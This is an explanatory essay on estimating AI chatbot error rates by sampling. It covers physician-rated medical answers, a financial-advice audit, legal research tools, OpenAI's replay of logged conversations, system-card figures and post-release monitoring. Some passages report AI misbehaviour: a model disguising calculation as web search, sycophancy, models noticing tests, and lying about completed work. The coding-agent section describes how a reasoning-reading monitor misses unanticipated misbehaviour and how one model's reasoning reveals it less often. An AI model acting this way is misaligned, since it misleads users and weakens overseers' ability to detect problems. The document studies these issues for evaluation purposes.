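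Fifteen physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama. The share of unsafe answers, which could harm a patient who acted on them, ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

Comparing these rates with Tiller's does not show how much the strained questions mattered. Draelos and colleagues called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, so an answer could fail because it was poorly organised or didn't ask about the patient's history. Tiller's definition required a plausible risk of harm or ineffective treatment, which is closer to "unsafe". The models and subjects also differed. Isolating the effect of the questions would require the same experts to rate the same chatbots' answers to both sets.

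The physicians had limited time, so only one assessed each question, and the study did not measure agreement between them. As in the EBU and BBC study, the same person rated all four chatbots' answers to a question, so the comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the rates themselves. Physicians who applied HealthBench's shared criteria disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, so a second panel could have reported noticeably different rates.

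Agreement can be much higher on a narrow subject. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, published in September 2026, covers only recurrent mouth ulcers. Its reviewers rated 150 answers to 30 researcher-written questions, and their agreement on safety had a kappa of 0.855.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, tested newer models by putting 11 search queries about a wrist injury to four chatbots. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful, but eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The sample is too small to rule out the 5% rate of harmful answers that Draelos and colleagues found for Claude in 2024, because the 95% upper bound is 6.6% even if the answers were independent.

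### What counts as a correct financial answer

Saturn, a British company, tested 18 AI models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, debt and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) reports that the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time on average. The best, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, failed 82%.

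To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list for that question, so many of the failures were omissions. Of the failed answers, 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together these account for about 32 of the 57 percentage points. If the incomplete answers contained nothing false, no more than 25% of all answers contained a false statement. Invented rules caused 6.1% of the failures (3.5% of all answers), and outdated guidance caused 2.3% (1.3% of all answers). A headline such as Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* does not distinguish incomplete answers from false ones, the same distinction that separated ISD's 29% from its 12% for voting questions.

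An all-or-nothing rule also makes questions with more required items harder to pass. If a chatbot includes each required item 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 43% of questions that require eight items and 12% of those that require 20. These figures happen to match Saturn's average pass rates for all questions and for hard ones, which combine several tax rules. The models may well have had more trouble understanding the hard questions, but longer lists alone could have produced the same drop. Reporting the share of required items in each answer would help separate the two explanations.

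Omissions can do as much harm as false statements, so the 57% is still a reasonable estimate of how often a model's answer to questions like these fell short of what Saturn thought a consumer needed. Its precision depends mainly on the number of questions (121) rather than the number of answers (10,285), so the standard error could be as high as 4.5 percentage points.

Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has an interest in showing that public chatbots are unreliable. Its chief executive used the results to call for regulation. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) credits the testing to a "domain team", but the summary does not state who marked the answers or how often the markers agreed.

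### Legal research tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered evaluation of AI tools for legal research. Researchers preregister a study by recording their plan before they collect results, which makes it harder to choose a convenient definition of failure afterwards.

The tools used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database of cases and statutes and a language model writes an answer from the documents it finds. Magesh and Surani found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although one vendor had advertised the method as "eliminating" hallucinations and another had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated more often.

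One confirmed hallucination refutes a promise that a product never hallucinates. The rate helps a lawyer decide how much to check. At 17%, a lawyer who asks six unrelated questions has a 67% chance of at least one hallucination. She doesn't know which answer contains it, so she has to check all six. The figures are for products from 2024 and don't show how often current versions fail.

Legal software that searches real documents can still make errors. It may find a genuine case from another state, or one that a higher court has since overturned. It can also state the law correctly but cite a case that does not support it. A checker who only confirms that the case exists will miss this.

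### Labels, places and patients

Expert labels cost more in some fields than in others. The table shows how many labels $10,000 would buy at invented but plausible rates, and how precisely an auditor could estimate a 10% error rate from a simple random sample of that size.

| Checker | Pay per hour | Time per answer | Number of labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworker | $30 | 5 minutes | 4,000 | 0.9 points |
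| Physician | $150 | 10 minutes | 400 | 2.9 points |
| Lawyer who reads the cited cases | $300 | 30 minutes | 66 | 7.2 points |

Financial and legal answers depend heavily on place and date. Saturn's questions concern British rules, so its 57% figure does not apply to the American advisers who read about it in Randall's article. But a question can usually specify both in a few words, such as "in England, for the current tax year", so that the checker can look up the rule.

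Medical answers depend more on the patient, who may not know which facts matter. Draelos and colleagues give the example of a chatbot recommending salty broth during an illness, advice that could harm a week-old baby. This also applies to seemingly low-risk subjects such as diet. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports that all five chatbots tested gave some potentially harmful content when asked 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The researchers argue that the main issue is whether a chatbot detects when ordinary nutrition advice becomes a matter of clinical safety.

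The result of a medical audit can depend heavily on how much information the questions contain. Cha describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, gave 21 models 29 cases based on a medical reference book. With limited information about the patient, the models jumped to conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time. They did well at later stages, when they had more information. An audit that uses full case descriptions will therefore overstate how well a chatbot answers someone who types only "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?", a question from the study by Draelos and colleagues.

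### Weighting errors by severity

An auditor can weight each error by the harm it could do, then add up the weights. The table compares two hypothetical medical chatbots that each gave 1,000 answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 98 | 45 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 5 |
| All errors | 100 | 50 |
| Weighted total, one severe error = 10 minor | 118 | 95 |
| Weighted total, one severe error = 100 minor | 298 | 545 |

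Chatbot B makes half as many errors as A, but it ranks below A once a severe error counts as more than about 18 minor ones, and looks much worse at 100. Nobody can calculate the right weight from the answers, because it is a judgement about how bad the harms are. In finance, the money at stake is a natural weight. Actuarial Post reports that one of Claude Haiku 4.5's pension errors could have cost a saver £17,500 in tax. Medicine has no such common unit, and neither does law when a client could lose custody of a child.

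Weighting also makes the comparison less precise. With a weight of 100, the gap between the two chatbots is 247 points, but its standard error is about 265 because the result depends almost entirely on seven severe errors. The auditor therefore could not rule out chance. Oversampling answers to high-risk questions would help if the estimate corrects for the oversampling.

Severity has a similar effect in real audits. In Draelos and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave fewer problematic answers than Llama but was equally likely to give an unsafe one. In the mouth ulcer study, reviewers found 16 potentially unsafe answers, and the differences between the five chatbots could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). When the researchers left out five errors they considered minor, the p-value fell to 0.08, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. They had also classified the errors by severity only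 after the results were in. An auditor who uses weights should also publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Testing answers and testing people

An answer can be correct in general but wrong for the person who acts on it. Actuarial Post lists advice to pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first among the serious failures in Saturn's study, because someone who follows it instead of paying rent or council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. A checker might still pass the advice, since paying in that order is usually the cheapest way to clear several debts.

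An appropriate answer helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has the relevant facts. If 70% of users supply those facts and 80% of those who get the right advice follow it correctly, only about half of all users do the right thing because of the chatbot. An audit that gives the chatbot all the facts and checks only its answers would report 90%.

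People may not follow good advice because it is hard to read. The answers in Tiller's study required a college reading level. The wrist injury study scored its answers on several readability scales and compared them with a sixth-grade target. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, the models' typical scores ranged from grade 8 for ChatGPT 5.5 to grade 11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

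Most audits end after a single exchange. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which put 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain to five chatbots, acknowledges that real consultations often involve incomplete histories, follow-up questions and emotion. In a single-exchange test, a chatbot that asks a parent for the child's age before answering may look less helpful than one that guesses, although asking would serve the parent better.

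Studies that measure how a model's answers affect people are less common than audits of the answers themselves. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found 16 studies on preventive care and recovery after treatment. Eleven evaluated the chatbots' output, and the evidence on what happened to participants was limited and mixed. One study reported better health after a small, short exercise programme. In another, AI-generated corrections of false beliefs about vaccines sometimes backfired among participants with stronger pseudoscientific beliefs. Checking the corrections against medical evidence would not have revealed this effect, because it depended on who read them.

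To measure whether a chatbot helps, researchers can give people a realistic problem, randomly assign them to use either the chatbot or their usual source, and compare the two groups' decisions. The comparison is needed because a chatbot that leads 60% of people to the right decision is an improvement if only 50% would have reached it without the chatbot, and harmful if 70% would have. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% probability takes just under 400 people in each group. Researchers should also test the chatbot alone on the same problems. If it does well but its users do badly, the problem is in how they interact, and a more accurate model might not help.

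People already make such decisions outside experiments. Cha cites a West Health and Gallup survey of about 5,600 American adults, which estimates that about 14 million people skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of something AI told them. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, and some of those people may have needed urgent care. Researchers would have to follow up with the patients to find out how many, because even labeling every AI answer correctly would not show who skipped a visit.

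## Samples of real traffic taken by developers and operators

Companies that run chatbots have logs of what people asked and what the chatbot answered, which most outside auditors lack. The companies can sample these logs to see how the current model behaves, or test a new model on the same conversations before releasing it. OpenAI does both and reports some of the results in *system cards*, the safety documents it publishes with its models.

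### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Software first removes account identifiers and personal details from ChatGPT conversations. The researchers then draw user messages at random, each equally likely, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model labels each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers check the forecast by labelling a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way.

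Replayed conversations include follow-up questions that depend on earlier messages, whereas invented questions are usually complete and stand alone. For example, a resident might ask a benefits chatbot what counts as income, read the answer and then type "ok so do i get it or not". A replay includes both messages and the answer in between. Replayed conversations also contain each kind of question about as often as users ask it. GOV.UK Chat's two pilots produced 26,000 real questions that its operator could, in principle, put to each new version.

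Real conversations can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated review of replayed answers would have caught this before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that they knew of in the period they studied, so this finding is weak evidence that the review would catch others.

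A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with close to 100% of conventional tests.

### What replay distorts

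When a logged conversation is replayed to test a new model, the new model has to continue a conversation that the old one shaped. If the old benefits chatbot quoted last year's limit of $2,000, the resident's next message might be "should I cut my hours to get under it?" The new model may then repeat an error it would never have made itself, or get credit for correcting it. If the old model always asked for the household size, the replay also can't show whether the new one would have asked.

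The replay ends after one answer, so it doesn't show whether the user understood it or asked something harder next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. People may also bring new kinds of tasks to a more capable model, and old conversations won't include them.

Removing personal details can change the right answer. If the software deletes a county name from a question about where to apply, the new model has to guess, and the judge may count the guess as an invented fact. OpenAI suspects in the GPT-5.5 card that its removal process caused false alarms in the category "fabricated facts". A benefits office could replace each county with another that has the same rules. It should not round incomes, since $2,390 and $2,410 fall on opposite sides of the limit.

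To find out which distortions matter most, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations after release. Because the earlier turns were its own, any difference from its real answers, beyond chance, had to come from the replay software and tools. Comparing these results with GPT-5.4's answers in conversations from GPT-5.2 isolated the effect of using old conversations. The replay software caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, but with a perfect copy of the real software, the worst would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

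That forecast was for calculator hacking. The replay predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, but it occurred in 35.2. The old turns therefore distorted the results less than one might expect, at least between models released a few months apart.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the GPT-5 series were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's older *challenging prompts*, which come from real conversations that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases that both methods covered and in which the real rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and challenging prompts 7 times.

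Replay did less well against a forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better than the forecast's. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, replay was closer in eight, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

The GPT-5.4 test was only partly a prediction, because the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and registered new ones afterwards, before looking at the outcomes. They then found mistakes in the figures for the competing methods. Correcting these weakened the evidence that replay beats challenging prompts (the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047), and they no longer describe that result as confirmatory.

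Replay also detects only fairly common failures. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. The benefits chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, so a failure at that rate would occur about six times a year, and replaying a whole month would usually miss it.

### OpenAI's three frames

The GPT-5.5 card has results from three sampling frames, all of which come from real conversations.

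| Frame | How conversations enter it | Example result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | Earlier models gave poor answers | 17.8% of answers to harassment prompts broke the rules |
| Representative prompts | A sample broadly like recent GPT-5.4 traffic | 0.056% of all answers would break the harassment rules |
| Flagged conversations | Users reported a factual error | 3% fewer answers with an error than GPT-5.4 |

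The rate for challenging prompts is about 320 times the rate for representative ones. Both rates could be right if about one real message in 320 were as difficult as the challenging prompts and the rest never caused a violation. OpenAI warns that the higher rate does not represent average traffic, because those prompts were selected to be challenging. The representative rate was measured without the filters and other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects the rate users see to be lower than 0.056%.

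Flagged conversations are selected in a different way, because someone had to notice an error and report it. They therefore contain many visible mistakes and few convincing ones. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra card that it expects much higher error rates in flagged conversations than in ordinary use.

Difficult prompts also misrepresent which problems are most common. The table uses GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, and the last two columns are rates per 100,000 answers.

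| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Replay forecast | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on graphic violence as on sexual content when tested on challenging prompts, but in real traffic, sexual content violations were eight times as common as graphic violence violations. A developer trying to prevent the most violations would have wrongly started with graphic violence if they had relied on the challenging prompts.

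The extremism result probably comes from a very small set. OpenAI's published scores for that category, such as 0.981, 0.943 and 0.925, all match whole numbers of prompts out of 53. Even with no failures in 53 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.5%.

Changes measured on a selected set of messages sometimes match changes in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The main GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o for sycophancy on fixed messages that could provoke it. OpenAI also gave the new model to some users and compared random samples of real answers. Sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

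In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm with difficult users. It gave safe answers 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports no increase in bad answers about self-harm in live experiments, but such answers are so rare that a live test could easily miss a change. If they rose from 4 to 8 in 100,000, detecting the increase with 80% probability would take about 590,000 answers from each model.

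### Why past failures favour a new model

Almost any new model looks like an improvement when it is tested on a set of past failures. Suppose an old benefits chatbot always gets 4% of questions wrong, gets another 60% wrong one time in ten, and gets the rest right, for an overall error rate of 10%. The operator collects 1,000 of its wrong answers, 400 on questions it always gets wrong and 600 on questions it usually gets right.

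If the operator puts these 1,000 questions to the same chatbot again, the chatbot will get the 400 wrong but only about 60 of the 600. Its errors will fall by about 54% even though the chatbot has not changed. The operator should therefore compare a new version's errors with the roughly 460 from the rerun instead of the original 1,000.

| | Errors on the 1,000 selected questions | Error rate in all traffic |
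|---|---|---|
| Old version, original answers | 1,000 | 10% |
| Old version, asked again | about 460 | 10% |
| New version with unrelated weaknesses | about 100 | 10% |

Rerunning the old version removes the effect of chance, but the last row shows a remaining bias in favor of the new version. The new version is no more accurate overall, but it persistently fails on different questions from the old one, and most of those are not in the set. Real models tend to find the same questions difficult, so the bias is usually smaller than in this example. The operator can avoid it by running both versions on a random sample of traffic or by building the set from the failures of both.

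OpenAI reruns older models on its challenging prompts and flagged conversations, which is necessary because the tests also change. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, GPT-5.3 Instant failed 9.6% of hate prompts and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 17.3%. In the August document, neither model failed any. OpenAI warns that its prompts, policies and graders change between documents, which most likely explains the difference.

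Tests on flagged conversations may still favour newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but was much less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. If some of the reports came from users of GPT-5.5, that model was tested on its own known mistakes. Breaking down the results by the model that made the original error would show how much this affected the comparison.

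### Rerunning the old model on representative traffic

The replay software makes some failures look rarer or more common than they are. When the prompts are representative, rerunning the old model on them and comparing its replay with the new model's cancels much of this error.

In OpenAI's replay, GPT-5.4's harassment rate was 36.5 per 100,000 answers. GPT-5.2's rate in real traffic was 56.0, so comparing these two figures would have predicted a 35% fall. But GPT-5.2's rate in replay was only 37.6, so comparing the two replay rates would have predicted almost no change. The rate in real traffic rose by 13%, so both predictions were wrong about the direction, but the second was much closer.

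Readers who compare system cards can make the same mistake. The GPT-5.5 card estimates 56 harassment violations per 100,000 answers, and the GPT-5.6 card estimates 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the same updated software, so most of the apparent fall must have come from changes in how violations were measured.

The same comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one category in ten could appear to change by chance.

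### Factual accuracy in production

For the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI measured factual accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models answered with web search switched on, and a model judge with web access checked their answers.

| Comparison | Fall in the share of claims with any error | Fall in the share of answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Main GPT-5 model against GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
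| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 65% | 78% |

The answer rate fell further than the claim rate in both rows, but only the claim rate includes minor errors, so a model that mainly stopped making major ones would improve more in the last column. People agreed with the judge on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find real errors that people had missed.

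The card's percentages are all relative to an older model. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives absolute figures from OpenAI's later tests on prompts designed to resemble real conversations.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The GPT-5.5 card reports a much larger gap between the improvement in claims and the improvement in answers. On flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the 23% figure is possible only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. It more likely means that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

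OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten independent claims per answer and 4% were false, so 33.5% of its answers contained an error. Lowering the share of false claims by 23% would reduce this to 26.9% if answers still had ten claims. If they had about 12.5 claims, 32.4% would contain an error, which is roughly the 3% improvement OpenAI found. Whether users benefited depends on whether they needed the extra claims.

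Later results are more favourable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate statements on flagged conversations. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol then lowered error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on flagged conversations, prompts that call for many facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on the difficult questions but only about 30% on the other two sets, so its average would depend on the mix of questions.

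All three sets are deliberately difficult, and the hallucination sections of the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards use only flagged conversations. The results therefore show that newer models make fewer errors on these prompts, but not how often an ordinary ChatGPT answer is wrong. The 2025 card used a sampling frame better suited to estimating that rate.

### Monitoring a service after release

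An operator has to keep sampling the live log after release, because replaying a sample beforehand doesn't show what happens when rules, users or software change later. The benefits office could draw 100 random answers each week and save each one with the date, the chatbot's version and the documents it consulted. Sampling at fixed intervals can produce a skewed sample when the log has cycles, and random draws avoid this problem. A caseworker would label the answers, and a second would recheck some of them, including some that passed.

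A *control chart*, a method from factory inspection, can show when the error rate has drifted. If 10% of answers are normally wrong, the office expects about ten errors in a weekly sample of 100, with a standard error of three. It might investigate whenever a sample has 19 or more errors, which would happen by chance about once in four years. If the error rate doubled to 20%, 64% of weekly samples would reach that threshold. If it rose to 15%, the office would take six weeks on average to detect the change, and the chatbot would give about 7,000 extra wrong answers in that time.

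The office could detect the smaller rise sooner with a *cumulative sum*. Each week, it would add the number of errors above about 12 to a running total, or subtract the number below, and reset the total to zero if it became negative. A run of slightly bad weeks would then trigger an alarm even if no single week would. The average wait would fall to about four weeks, with about the same rate of false alarms.

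An alarm may mean that the chatbot has become worse or that residents have started to ask harder questions, perhaps because a new benefit was announced. Asking the chatbot the same set of questions every week helps staff tell which has happened, provided that they update the correct answers when the rules change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Staff who simply compare the months before and after an update could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

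The operator should decide in advance how to respond to each kind of result. A single answer that could make a family lose its housing might justify switching off that topic the same day, while an error in office hours can wait for the weekly total. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

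OpenAI also uses its models internally as *coding agents*, which write and run software for its staff, and has published figures on how it monitors them. A model reads the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. According to the GPT-5.5 card, people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. For GPT-6 Astra, the system monitors all work that involves tools and alerts staff who can stop it.

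Setting the threshold at severity 3 keeps the review workload small. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.6% of tasks, or about 7,400. Reading the records of those 7,400 tasks would need a large team.

With that threshold, reviewers may miss unfamiliar problems. OpenAI tested the monitor ten times on each of 21 real records that staff had rated severity 3, and it gave the right alarm 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3, so reviewers who read only the top levels would have missed most of them. OpenAI is developing further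 checks to pass unusual lower-rated cases to reviewers. The benefits office could get some of the same protection by adding a few random low-rated answers to each week's review.

GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above on the same tasks, so Astra's total was 53% lower. Part of this difference may be because the monitor missed more of Astra's failures. It relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.8% in the original work, which came from several models. Leaving out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test did not remove Astra's advantage.

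### People missing from the sample

OpenAI's ChatGPT replays include only conversations from users who let the company use them to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats (a more private mode), business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. People may choose a private mode for their most sensitive questions, and the answers to those questions could have a different error rate.

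Similar exclusions would affect the benefits chatbot. A parent with irregular earnings is more likely than others to upload pay slips, so leaving out attachments would remove some of the hardest cases. Suppose 20% of answers go to people who opt out, and 8% of the remaining answers are wrong. If people who opt out get wrong answers 20% of the time, the true error rate is 10.4%. Without any information about them, the operator can say only that the error rate is between 6.4% and 26.4%. Sampling more of the people who consented would not narrow this range much. The operator could instead pay volunteers to ask about sensitive situations if they agree that staff will read the answers.

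Feedback buttons leave out far more people. Suppose 2% of residents who get a wrong answer report it, and 0.2% of those who get a right answer report it because they dislike it. With 10,000 wrong answers and 90,000 right ones a month, the office receives 200 justified reports and 180 mistaken ones. If an update then makes wrong answers more convincing, and residents report only 1% of them, total reports fall by 26% although the chatbot is no more accurate.

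Reports are still a quick way to find errors to fix. Caseworkers could check all 380 reported answers in about 32 hours and find 200 wrong ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 38. To estimate the error rate, the office can treat the reported answers, which make up 0.38% of the total, as a separate stratum and sample the rest at random.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat these studies

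Outside researchers can't draw a new sample from ChatGPT's logs or check how OpenAI labelled the old one. The same is true of the data behind Anthropic's estimate that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Privacy is a good reason not to publish logs, but without them readers have to trust the company's choice of sample, exclusions and labels.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether public conversations could substitute for private traffic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with private traffic. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts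 from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat is least useful for newer kinds of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour associated with longer tasks and tool use, such as lying about completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. They could discover this only because they had the private data, so an outsider who used WildChat to test another company's model would not know how far to trust the result.

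Publishing forecasts before release would let readers hold a company to them, but only if the company later publishes comparable results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. It plans to make such checks possible in future cards, which it could do by keeping a copy of the old software and running it again after release.

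An outside auditor could also check the work without taking any conversations away. The auditor would choose the random numbers that select the sample, write the rubric, label some of the answers on the company's premises, and leave with only the totals. The sample would still exclude users who had opted out.
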